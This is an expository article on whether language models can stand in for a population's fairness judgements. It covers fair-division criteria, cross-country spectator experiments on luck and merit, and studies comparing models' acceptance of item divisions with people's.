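# Language models as proxies for diverse human fairness judgements

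## What it means for a model to stand in for people's fairness judgements

People often disagree about how to divide something scarce fairly, whether it is an inheritance, disaster relief or places in public housing. Economists and philosophers have proposed many formal criteria of fairness, but none has won general acceptance. Finding out what a particular public considers fair has required surveys and experiments, which cost money and take time. Researchers have recently begun to test a cheaper method, in which they ask a large language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, and treat its answers as an estimate of what people would have said.

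A language model is a *proxy* for people's fairness judgements when its answers are used in place of those of a particular group, the *target population*. Stating the group matters because views on fairness differ between and within countries, and without a named group there is no way to judge whether the model's answers are right.

Researchers use several names for this idea. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, use the term "AI surrogates", and many researchers call a batch of simulated answers a "silicon sample". *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), drawing on a recent review, distinguishes silicon samples from models that play believable characters, models that carry out tasks for people, and models that serve as experimental subjects in their own right. It is easy to mistake an experimental subject for a proxy. If a model splits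 ten dollars evenly in an economic game, the experimenter has learned something about the model, but only data from people can show whether the residents of some city would do the same.

### Why a model's answers might carry human views

Developers build a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next word in a vast body of text. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies. For example, if 60% of the sentences that open in a certain way go on to call a price rise unfair, the best probability for that continuation is 0.6. In post-training, people typically write or rate sample answers, and the developers adjust the model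 towards replies that follow instructions and help the user.

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that human social preferences enter a model through its training text in two ways. The text includes most published social science, which explicitly reports decades of findings on how much people value fairness and reciprocity. It also conveys these preferences implicitly, through ordinary writing in which people haggle, complain about prices or quarrel over who deserves what. Their oldest example is the prophet Amos, who denounces grain traders for shrinking the measure and raising the price. A model that predicts such text well has to learn something about what people resent in a seller.

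This is a good reason to look for human fairness views in a model, but a much weaker reason to trust the results. Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies in text, and that text is selected. People choose what to write and post, journals choose what to publish, and developers then choose what to keep, often by undisclosed criteria. Horton and colleagues accept that neither posts nor publications provide a complete or representative record. They also warn that a model may simply repeat the result of a famous experiment, which makes a fragile simulation look robust. Post-training adds another difficulty, because giving one user a helpful answer is a different goal from reproducing the range of answers a population would give. Hullman and colleagues cite several comparisons in which models' answers varied less than people's did. *Flattening* means that a model's answers for a group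 vary less than the answers of the group's members.

Researchers often try to restore the variety of human judgements with a *persona prompt*, which tells the model to answer as a person with stated characteristics such as age, income and political party. How well this works has to be tested, and it depends on the kind of match they want.

### Proposed uses

The most modest proposal is to test a survey on a model before paying people to take it. Horton and colleagues regard piloting as the most obvious use of simulated subjects, because a researcher can vary a question's wording many times, at trivial cost, and see whether the answers change. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), a study of disaster preparedness, seven model-based methods predicted 16 answers for each of 189 respondents from demographic details alone. The aim was to test whether such predictions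 could expose weak questions in advance, and the simulated answers stay out of the final dataset. A poor pilot does limited harm, since people answer the real survey afterwards, but it can still mislead researchers. If the model understates how much people disagree, a question about rationing will look less divisive than it is, and researchers will probably underestimate how many respondents they need.

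A bolder use is to forecast how the public would react to an allocation rule before a government adopts it. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) staged a mock referendum on public transport in Chicago and Houston with two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each simulated voter represented one community and judged 27 packages, which combined a fare, a sales tax and a fee on drivers, each at a low, medium or high level. The winning packages were broadly similar to those that a conventional travel-demand model ranked highest, except that the simulated voters were more averse to taxes. The result suggests that the votes were coherent and responsive to local conditions, but it does not show whether Chicagoans would have voted that way, because the benchmark was a mathematical model of travellers rather than a real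 vote.

The most demanding proposal is to let a model act for people whom nobody consults directly. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to replace individual members of groups of three to five people who were trying to agree on a statement about a political question. Their test is whether the group's decision procedure leads to outcomes that are worth the same to the participants, on average, when a representative replaces a person. The representative doesn't have to use the same words as that person. By this standard, how much a mistake matters depends on the procedure. Suppose four members of a group of five favour a division and one objects. If the objector's representative votes in favour, the result of a majority vote doesn't change, but under a unanimity rule the group adopts a division that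 the objector would have blocked.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a version with more human control, in which a person writes the initial input, an agent deliberates while the person is away, and the person can later inspect and correct what the agent said. Someone must still decide what the agent is for. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) contrasts a delegate, which mirrors what people say they want, with a trustee, which acts in their interests even where they would say something else. Agreement with people's stated judgements is the right test for a delegate, but a trustee could fail it and still be doing its job, so evidence about proxies is of little use in judging whether an agent is a good trustee.

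Simulating people who are hard to survey is the most appealing use of these models and also the hardest to check. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate elites, small minorities and people of the past, whose answers are scarce or impossible to get. Statisticians can use a modest human sample to correct the model's estimates. Without one, the user has to assume that a match between the model's answers and people's answers found elsewhere also holds for the group being simulated.

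### Planner, recipient and spectator

A fairness question also has to specify the judge's role. A *planner* proposes how to divide goods among other people, a *recipient* judges the share they received, and a *spectator* decides between other people's outcomes with nothing at stake. The same person can answer differently in each role, because a recipient has a stake in the result and often knows less about it.

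Two studies of fair division show how much the questions differ. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) made models planners, telling them how much each person valued each item and asking for the fairest allocation. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) made them recipients. In one of their prompts, the model is one of four pirates who have found ten items, which it values at 236 dollars in total. It receives a trophy and a jacket, which it values at 73 dollars together, and has to say whether the share is acceptable. The share is worth more than a quarter of the total, which would be 59 dollars. But the prompt does not include how the other three pirates split the rest, and one of them may hold a bundle that this pirate would much rather have. Whether the share is fair depends on whether it should be compared with an equal part of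 the total or with the other pirates' bundles, and the criteria below separate these two comparisons.

Comparing people with a model means little unless both have the same role and see the same information. A model that proposes the same divisions as human planners may not accept the same shares as human recipients.

### The criteria, with three items and two people

Hosseini and Khanna give a small example, with two people here called Ana and Ben, in which the main criteria conflict. Ana values items 1, 2 and 3 at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25. Each person's values add up to 100, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values.

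Three of the criteria use only each person's own valuations:

- A division is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share above their own. It is *envy-free up to one item* (EF1) if any envy would vanish once one item left the envied share.
- It is *proportional* if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation. For Ana and Ben that means at least 50 each.
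- It respects the *maximin share* if each person gets at least what they could guarantee themselves by sorting the items into *n* bundles and receiving the worst one. Ana's best sorting puts item 1 against items 2 and 3, which guarantees her 45. Ben's puts item 2 against items 1 and 3, which guarantees him 40.

Other criteria compare values across people, which assumes that a value of 35 means the same to Ana as to Ben. An *equitable* division minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off people. *Total welfare* is the sum of the values people place on their own shares. Under a criterion named after the philosopher John Rawls, the best division is the one that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

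If Ana gets item 1 and Ben gets items 2 and 3, her share is worth 45 to her and his is worth 65 to him. No other division gives the worse-off person more than 45. Ana could get more than that only by taking two or more items, which would leave Ben with at most one, worth no more than 40 to him. But Ana values Ben's two items at 55, so she envies him, and her 45 is below the proportional share of 50. The division is still envy-free up to one item, because if either of Ben's items were removed, Ana would value the other at less than her own share. She values item 2 at 20 and item 3 at 35.

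No division that gives every item to someone is free of envy. With three items and two people, one person gets at most one item and the other gets the rest. To avoid envy, the first person would need an item worth at least half of the total, or 50, but the most valuable single item is worth 45 to Ana and 40 to Ben. The same argument rules out a proportional division, even if some items go unused.

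| Division | Value to Ana, Ben | Gap | Total | Envy-free | EF1 | Proportional | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana 1; Ben 2 and 3 | 45, 65 | 20 | 110 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ana 1 and 3; Ben 2 | 80, 40 | 40 | 120 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ana 1; Ben 2; item 3 unused | 45, 40 | 5 | 85 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ana 3; Ben 1; item 2 unused | 35, 35 | 0 | 70 | no | yes | no | no |

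Total welfare is highest, at 120, when each item goes to the person who values it more. Ana then gets 80 and Ben gets 40, so Ben envies Ana, whose bundle he values at 60. Perfect equality is possible, at 35 each, if Ana takes item 3, Ben takes item 1 and nobody gets item 2. But Ana would still envy Ben, because she values item 1 at 45, and both would be worse off than under the division that gives 45 and 65.

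In the first three rows of the table, Ana has item 1 and Ben has item 2, so the rows differ only in who gets item 3. Giving it to Ben does the most for the worst-off person, giving it to Ana produces the most value, and giving it to nobody avoids envy. Reasonable people could defend any of these choices, and a survey would probably find some support for each, so a proxy has to represent this kind of disagreement.

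As Han and colleagues note, the criteria leave out need, merit and earlier disadvantage. If Ana had earned the items, or Ben could not pay his rent, many people's judgements would change, but the numbers in the table would stay the same.

### Matching individuals, the majority or the spread

Suppose a survey asks the target population about the division (45, 65), and 60% call it fair while 40% call it unfair. A model could get at least three things right about this result.

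*Pointwise agreement* is the share of individual human answers that the model's answers match. *Majority agreement* is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is also the most common human answer. Han and colleagues score models on both. *Distributional agreement* is how closely the spread of the model's answers matches the spread of the human ones.

Suppose 60% of people answer "fair" and 40% answer "unfair". A model that always answers "fair" matches 60% of individuals and always matches the majority, but its answers don't show that anyone disagrees. A model that answers at random, "fair" 60% of the time and "unfair" 40% of the time, matches only 52% of individuals on average. The model and a given person both say "fair" with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both say "unfair" with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Over many repetitions, though, this model reproduces the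 60/40 split, and its most common answer matches the majority.

Suppose there are two possible views and a share *p* of people hold the majority one, where *p* is between one half and one. A model that always gives the majority view matches a share *p* of people. A model that answers at random, giving each view as often as people do, matches only *p*² + (1 − *p*)² on average, which is smaller. Tuning a model for pointwise agreement, without giving it information that distinguishes one person from another, therefore pushes it towards giving the majority view every time.

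A model can predict the right split of judgements and still be wrong about who holds which. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents call a housing rule fair and 40 call it unfair. A model could predict the same split but assign "fair" to all 40 objectors, in which case only 20 of its 100 predictions would be correct. That might not matter for estimating how much opposition the rule will meet, but it would matter a great deal if the model were voting on behalf of those 100 people, or if someone wanted to know which neighbourhoods object.

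A model that predicted every individual's answers perfectly would achieve all three kinds of agreement, but real models fall far short of that, and an imperfect model can do well on one kind and poorly on another. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, show this with questions about vaccines, which are not fairness judgements but raise the same measurement problem. They gave three models, none at the top of its maker's range, the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans who had taken a national survey, and asked the models to predict each person's answers. About 30% of the respondents had not agreed that vaccines are safe, and most of these had chosen the neutral option. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that all 340 would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstated disagreement, predicting that 34% would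 disagree when only 4% had. A model can therefore misstate the spread of opinion by exaggerating disagreement as well as by flattening it.

Huang and Lee then rewrote the prompt in the style of a formal survey record. On a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, with three possible answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error for individuals fell by 0.044 of a step on the scale, but its overall distribution of answers moved 0.038 of a step further from the real one. Both effects were small and narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of comparisons. When the researchers averaged over several versions of the prompt, the worsening of the distribution was significant after that correction, but the individual errors no longer shrank. Weighted kappa, a standard score of agreement, rose. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the error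 expected if predictions and answers were unrelated. That expected error grows when a model scatters its predictions more widely, so kappa can improve while the predictions get slightly worse, as happened here. For the other two models, the same rewrite brought the distribution closer to the human one. Researchers who need the spread of views therefore have to measure it directly for the model and prompt they use.

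## How people's own fairness judgements differ

Checking whether a model reproduces a population's spread of views requires measuring that spread in people. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in September 2026, is the largest such measurement. More than 65,000 people in 60 countries decided, as spectators with nothing at stake, how to split real money between two strangers.

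### The design of the 60-country experiment

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) described the design in a draft presentation, also called *Fairness Across the World*. They hired workers through an online labour market to do a short job, put them in pairs, and assigned 6 dollars to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. The polling company Gallup recruited the spectators through its 2018 World Poll, with a representative sample of at least 1,000 people in each country. Each spectator decided about one real pair.

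The researchers assigned spectators at random to one of three versions of the decision:

- In the luck version, a lottery had picked the worker who got the 6 dollars. The spectator could leave the split at (6, 0), change it to (4.5, 1.5) or equalize it at (3, 3).
- In the merit version, the 6 dollars had gone to the more productive worker. The options were the same.
- In the cost version, a lottery had again picked the winner, but half of any money taken from the winner disappeared on the way. The options were (6, 0), (3.6, 1.2) and (2, 2).

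To score a choice, the researchers divided the gap between the two workers' incomes by their total income. They treat this ratio as equivalent, for two people, to the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. The three options score 1, 0.5 and 0 in every version, because the middle option always leaves the winner with three times as much as the loser. Participants were randomly assigned to versions, so any difference in average scores beyond sampling error must come from the one feature that changed.

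In the 2020 draft, replacing luck with merit as the reason for the inequality raised the average Gini by 0.259, while adding a high cost to redistribution raised it by only 0.050. *A global geography of justice*, an account of the 2025 working paper in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives figures that imply a larger merit effect, 0.312, and almost the same cost effect. In both sources, the reason for the inequality affected people's choices at least five times as much as the cost of redistribution.

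The method grew out of an earlier experiment in the United States and Norway. *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, models the spectator's choice in that experiment. In the model, *m* is the share of the money the spectator thinks the loser should get, *y* is the share the spectator actually gives, *c* is the cost of redistribution and β is the weight on fairness. The spectator chooses *y* to maximize −(β/2)(*y* − *m*)² − *cy*, which gives *y* = *m* − *c*/β. When redistribution is free, spectators give the share they think is fair, so the choice reveals *m*. When it has a cost, they give less, and the reduction is larger for people who put less weight on fairness. A spectator who thinks the loser should get nothing has *m* = 0 and gives nothing whatever the cost, so a country with many such people could show a small cost effect even if everyone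 else there disliked waste.

### From choices to fairness views

The researchers sort people into three views. Egalitarians consider the inequality unfair whatever its source, meritocrats consider it fair only when it comes from better performance, and libertarians consider it fair even when it comes from luck. A single choice doesn't always reveal a spectator's view, since both egalitarians and meritocrats could split the money equally after a lottery. The researchers therefore compare the luck and merit groups to estimate the share of the whole population that holds each view.

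Suppose 30% of spectators in the merit version split the money equally and 70% give more to the better worker. In the luck version, 25% leave everything with the lottery winner and 5% let the winner keep the larger part. The egalitarian share is the 30% who split equally even when one worker performed better. The libertarian share is the 25% who leave everything with the lottery winner. The meritocratic share is 40%, which is the 70% who accept inequality from merit minus the 30% who accept at least some inequality from luck. The remaining 5% fit none of the three views.

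Meritocrats, libertarians and egalitarians together made up 87% of spectators in the United States and Norway. The share of meritocrats was similar in the two countries, at 37.5% of the Americans and 42.5% of the Norwegians, even though people most often associate that view with America. The countries differed mainly in the other two groups, with more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

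These labels seem to reflect views that people hold outside the experiment. Harrs and Sterba (2025), in *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, combined similar games with surveys in the United States and five European countries, and found large differences between the three types in support for tax and transfer policies. The exact share of each type is less certain. Il Sole 24 Ore reports about 50% meritocrats, 30% egalitarians and just under 20% libertarians across the 60 countries, with over 60% meritocrats in Northern Europe and North America. This regional figure is far above the earlier American and Norwegian estimates. The earlier experiment offered seven splits and the global one offered three, which may explain some of the gap. This difference is a good reason to give a model the same options as the people it is supposed to match.

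### Differences between societies

Countries disagree much more about luck than about merit. The table shows how seven of them rank among the 60 in the 2020 draft. Rank 1 means the least inequality left in place, or the smallest effect of replacing luck with merit.

| Country | Inequality from luck | Inequality from merit | Effect of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
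| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

Differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, because a typical country had only about a thousand spectators spread over three versions. The large contrasts are more informative. Americans ranked in the middle in accepting inequality from luck but near the top in accepting inequality from merit. India and Bangladesh both showed very small merit effects, for nearly opposite reasons. Indians left most lottery winners' gains alone, while Bangladeshis accepted less inequality from merit than people in any other country.

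Almås and colleagues conclude that the meritocratic view is most common in the Western world. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per head. This is strong for data of this kind, but it leaves about 60% of the variance between countries unexplained. Egyptians and Jordanians equalized lottery gains more than Germans or Spaniards did, and their choices depended more on merit than Americans' did. A language model that had learned only that Westerners reward merit and others don't would mispredict people's choices in all of these countries.

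China is the hardest case to interpret because published accounts disagree on whether most people there accept inequality that comes from luck. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the journal article, majorities in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Il Sole 24 Ore puts the share who accept such inequality at 35 to 40% in China and parts of East Asia. In a separate survey that Science Norway covered, about 20% of Chinese adults thought the government should not redistribute income at all, and the researchers classified them as libertarians.

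Researchers also disagree about what the Chinese choices mean. A libertarian would leave the money at (6, 0), but so would someone who felt uneasy about interfering. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2024) raises this second possibility, and survey answers lend it some support. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a study in which Chinese respondents, much like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. In Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists behind the global study, suggests that "luck" may not mean the same thing everywhere, because people in some cultures believe that nothing happens by chance.

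The pattern appears in children as young as five. Tungodden describes a follow-up in which Chinese five-year-olds accepted luck-based inequality almost as much as Chinese adults did, while Norwegian children accepted practically none. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), summarizes a related comparison of adults deciding for children. People in Shanghai believed more strongly than Norwegians that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who believed this allowed more inequality. Some of them may have done so to teach that lesson rather than because they thought the inequality was fair, and either motive would lead to the same split.

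Older evidence of differences between societies comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues published a study of 15 small-scale societies and found that behaviour departed substantially from pure selfishness in all of them. How much a society took part in markets and how much its members gained from cooperating predicted how people played, but their individual characteristics did not. This is the clearest case here of variation between groups, though people within a society may still have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Ultimatum offers are also an imperfect measure of fairness, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will offer a decent share too.

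### Disagreement inside countries

Average differences between countries can hide disagreement within them, as the comparison of the United States and Norway shows. With about 1,000 spectators in each country, Americans left an average Gini of 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24, a difference close to that between the two countries' actual income distributions. Yet 42.3% of the Americans split the money equally, and 14.8% of the Norwegians left one worker with everything.

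By a rough estimate from these figures, the difference between the two countries accounts for only about 5% of the variance in spectators' choices. The estimate assumes that every spectator who chose a partial split left a Gini of about 0.42, the value the averages imply. Most of the remaining variance is disagreement among people of the same nationality, and a little comes from the three versions of the decision. Politics explains some of this disagreement, since conservatives accepted more inequality in both countries, but the political gap within each country was smaller than the gap between the countries.

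Fairness judgements also vary with age and family background. In Norwegian experiments that Almås and colleagues review, most fifth-graders were egalitarian, but from seventh grade onwards meritocratic views were most common. Among 15-year-olds, those from families with both low income and low education were more likely to split equally.

Elites differ from their compatriots too. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University, who are likely to end up in positions of influence. When a lottery had decided earnings, the students left an average Gini of 0.43 after redistribution, compared with 0.29 in four representative American samples combined. When performance had decided earnings, the gap was smaller, at 0.61 against 0.57. Making redistribution costly raised the students' Gini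 by 0.21, while representative American samples barely respond to the cost. The gap in the lottery case is large for two groups in one country, but it may not be due to elite status alone, because only 56% of the students were born in the United States.

The standard method classified 22.6% of the students as meritocrats, 23.2% as libertarians and 9.9% as egalitarians. The other 44.3% fitted none of the three views. Because each student made all three decisions, Preuss and colleagues could examine how the unclassified students chose. Many of them redistributed more after luck than after performance but still let the lottery winner keep somewhat more than half. This position is coherent, but a model limited to the three standard types would never reproduce it.

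### What splitting six dollars leaves out

An experiment with two strangers and a small sum of money leaves out most of what makes real allocation difficult. Heirs have a history with each other and with the person who died. A rota distributes burdens that people can take in turns. A waiting list distributes places that can't be divided, among people whose needs differ, and the spectators knew nothing about either worker's needs. Their choices are good evidence of how people judge luck, merit and cost, but hardly any evidence of who they think should get the next free flat.

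People's fairness judgements also depend on the kind of luck involved, such as winning a lottery, having wealthy parents or being born a particular sex. Lu (2024), in *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice*, added the workers' parents to the experiment, so that some workers owed their earnings to money their parents had passed on, and found that Americans were strongly averse to the resulting inequality. Huang and Mo (2023), in *Meritocracy as a WEIRD Phenomenon*, found that people everywhere objected to inequality based on family wealth, but that people in many countries outside the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic group often considered gender, racial and religious hierarchies fair.

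Judgements about merit may be simpler, at least in America. In the merit version, a worker who did slightly better got all the money. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) summarizes experiments with more than 7,000 Americans, in which people widely accepted extreme inequality even when the winner barely outperformed the runner-up.

Spectators in these experiments also know exactly why one worker has more, whereas in real disputes people often disagree about the cause. Two meritocrats can judge the same salary differently because one attributes it to hard work and the other to connections. The global study measured such beliefs separately and found them uncorrelated with the fairness preferences people revealed in the experiment. Predicting reactions to a tax or a housing rule therefore requires data on both beliefs and preferences.

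Fehr and Wu, in *An agenda for real-world fairness research to inform policy and organizations*, raise two further problems. First, real redistribution involves a range of incomes, and people choose whom to compare themselves with. They consider inequality among their co-workers considerably more unfair than inequality in general. Second, because spectators have no stake of their own, their choices cannot show how much weight they give to fairness when it costs them money.

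Country averages lose still more information. If everyone in one country chooses (4.5, 1.5), while half the people in another choose (6, 0) and the other half choose (3, 3), both countries have an average Gini of 0.5. A proxy that always answered (4.5, 1.5) would match everyone in the first country and nobody in the second. Real populations can be more like the second country. In *Great Plains, Few Peaks*, a study of what people consider fair differences in pay, Bechert and Osberg (2026) argue that the interesting differences between countries are how far an inegalitarian minority departs from the egalitarian majority and how that minority becomes influential.

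## Fair-division questions put to both people and models

Fair-division questionnaires ask how to share several indivisible items among people who value them differently. They suit comparisons between people and language models because everything the judge knows fits in a short text, so researchers can give a model the same information a person had. Han and colleagues compared models with people who judged their own shares, while Hosseini and Khanna compared them with people who planned a division for others. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, also had models plan divisions for others, using thousands of problems, but had no human comparison group.

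### Four pirates and ten items

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that produced the human answers Han and colleagues used. The experiment ran in the spring of 2024 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 150 participants, mostly in the United States and Canada. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items and judged ten divisions from that pirate's point of view. The pirates' values for the items were random amounts from 1 to 50 dollars.

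The task had five versions, with 30 people in each. In one example, a pirate values the whole treasure at 241 dollars and receives a jacket and a rum barrel worth 58 dollars to her.

- **Own share only.** She sees her own bundle, but not how the others split the rest. The question is whether she finds her share acceptable.
- **All bundles.** She also sees what each of the others received, and how much she would value it: 17, 73 and 93 dollars. The question is the same.
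- **All bundles, with a swap.** She sees the same information, but the question is whether she wants to keep her bundle or swap with another pirate. Keeping it counts as judging it fair.
- **All bundles and others' values.** She also learns how much each of the others values their own bundle and hers. The question is whether her share is acceptable.
- **All bundles and others' values, with a swap.** She has all of this information and can keep her bundle or swap.

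The researchers chose each division to meet a particular criterion. Some were envy-free or proportional. Others met only a weaker standard from the participant's point of view. In the maximin-share cases, the participant always got less than a quarter of the total value, and in the EF1 cases the participant always envied somebody. Others were *proportional up to one item*, meaning one more item would have brought the participant up to a quarter. At the extremes, the participant's bundle was either just below the maximin share or worth at least half of the treasure.

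People only partly distinguished between these standards. When asked directly, they accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of shares that were proportional only up to one item, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did judge envy-free divisions fair more often than divisions that were envy-free only up to one item (EF1). Hosseini and colleagues found that people judged their shares fairer when they could see everyone's bundle, when the others' values stayed private, and when they were asked whether their share was acceptable rather than whether they would swap it.

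### How often models and people agreed

Han and colleagues paired each of the 150 people with a run of each model. In each run, the model received the same ten questions as the person, in the same order, with its earlier answers kept in the conversation. This gave about 1,500 answers per model to 372 distinct questions. The table shows how often the models matched people, and how often people and models judged four kinds of division fair.

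| | Pointwise agreement | Majority agreement | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 81% | 66% | 46% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 82% | 97% | 64% | 19% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 82% | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 73% | 94% | 55% | 7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% | 100% | 47% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 69% | 96% | 48% | 0% | 5% |
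| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 68% | 74% | 41% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% | 94% | 53% | 10% | 12% |

Pointwise agreement ranged from 55 to 67%, and majority agreement from 60 to 82%. These results are weak: by a rough calculation from the human acceptance rates, a program that always answered "acceptable" or "keep" would match about 55% of individual answers, only slightly fewer than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma did.

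Larger models and stronger reasoning didn't improve agreement. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did best on both measures, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, did worst. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the study, ranked in the middle on pointwise agreement and near the bottom on majority agreement.

The majority figures are uncertain because each question had only about four human answers. Suppose 60% of the public would accept a certain share. Four people drawn at random would split evenly 35% of the time, and most of them would reject the share 18% of the time. So some of the models' apparent errors probably arose because the human answers didn't reflect the public's majority view. This can't explain the whole gap between Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, because both were compared with the same human answers.

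Models agreed with people most on very small and very large bundles, where people also agreed most with one another. Agreement was lower for proportional shares and, for four of the six models in a follow-up analysis, lower still for shares that met only the maximin or up-to-one-item standard. A model can therefore get a good overall score mostly from easy cases, even though somebody might want a proxy's help with the cases that divide people.

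Running a model 150 times is also a poor substitute for asking 150 people. Some people were consistently more accepting than others, and these stable differences accounted for 3 to 29% of the variation in human answers, depending on the version of the task. For most of the models Han and colleagues tested, the figure was close to zero, so the runs were in effect repeated answers from a single respondent.

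### A quarter of the treasure as a cut-off

The people and the models ranked the criteria in much the same order, with envy-free divisions first, proportional ones second and the weaker standards last, but they had different thresholds for accepting a division. The difference was clearest in the version that showed participants only their own bundle, where people accepted about 80% of the shares that were proportional or slightly below proportional. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share and at most 3% of the shares that fell short, as if they had calculated a quarter of the total and refused anything less.

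This helps explain why stronger models weren't better proxies. A model that does the arithmetic perfectly and applies an exact cut-off will disagree with people who treat $58 out of $241 as close enough to a quarter.

DeepSeek-70B may be only an apparent exception. Its acceptance rates for the weaker standards are close to the human ones, but in the own-share version it also rejected 30% of the bundles worth at least half of the treasure, which almost everyone accepted. Its leniency may come as much from inconsistency as from any human-like tolerance, and acceptance rates averaged over many questions can't separate the two.

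Han and colleagues point out that a stricter rule is not safer, because an exactly fair division often doesn't exist when items can't be split. A model that negotiates for someone and holds out for a full quarter may block a deal that the person would have accepted.

### Swaps that help, harm or give

The last version of the task shows more about motives, because participants knew how a swap would affect the other pirate. Han and colleagues sorted the possible swaps into three kinds and counted how often each respondent made each kind when it was available.

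| | Both gain or neither loses | Participant gains, other loses | Other gains, participant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 72% | 17% |
| Four models (Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.6-Terra) | 83–85% | 97–99% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 85% | 79% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 67% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 35% | 0% |

Every model took mutually beneficial swaps far more often than people did. Six of the seven never gave value away, and Gemma did so once, judging by the percentages. The models varied more in selfishness. Four took nearly every swap that helped them at someone else's expense, while DeepSeek-R1 declined most of these and was less selfish than people by this measure.

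People's generosity is harder to establish than the table suggests. The percentages imply that people gave up value to benefit another pirate in only seven swaps, out of about 40 chances. Han and colleagues see these swaps as consistent with concern for others, but a few careless answers would look the same. Carelessness could also explain some of the mutually beneficial swaps that people missed. The finding that models trade more efficiently than people is solid whatever the reason for those misses, but the evidence that models are less generous is weaker.

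Hosseini and colleagues concluded that selfishness was the main motive behind people's swaps too. People were less selfish when they knew more about what the others valued, and only DeepSeek-R1 clearly showed the same pattern.

### The question changes the criterion

With all the bundles visible, people judged 73% of divisions fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% when asked whether they wanted to swap. Phi-4 showed a similar drop, from 63% to 26%. The rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra hardly changed, because both models rejected most shares under either question. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 25% to 46%, which fits its tendency to avoid swaps that would harm someone.

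The two questions probably don't measure the same thing. Someone can consider their share fair and still prefer another pirate's bundle. They might accept a swap just to do better, so accepting one is little evidence that they felt wronged. A model that matches people's answers to one question may therefore not match their answers to the other.

Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 to see which criteria the models applied. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the main criterion in each of 4,500 answers.

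- When the prompt showed only the model's own bundle, between 75 and 100% of the reasoning rested on proportionality.
- When the prompt offered a swap, the reasoning turned to the model's own gain in 65 to 97% of cases, unless the division was envy-free.
- When the prompt showed all the bundles and asked about acceptability, the answer depended on the other pirates' values. If they were private, proportionality was the criterion in 28 to 47% of cases. If they were public, envy-freeness was the criterion in 56 to 95%.
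- When the division was envy-free, the reasoning usually appealed to envy-freeness whatever the question.

A second labelling model agreed reasonably well with the first (kappa 0.70). But both had been told which criterion each division met, and the second sometimes just repeated it. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what produced an answer. Still, the pattern fits the answers. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% of the proportional and slightly smaller shares when shown only its own bundle and 19% when shown everyone's, presumably because some proportional shares now looked worse than a neighbour's. With the same change, people's acceptance rose slightly, from 80% to 86%.

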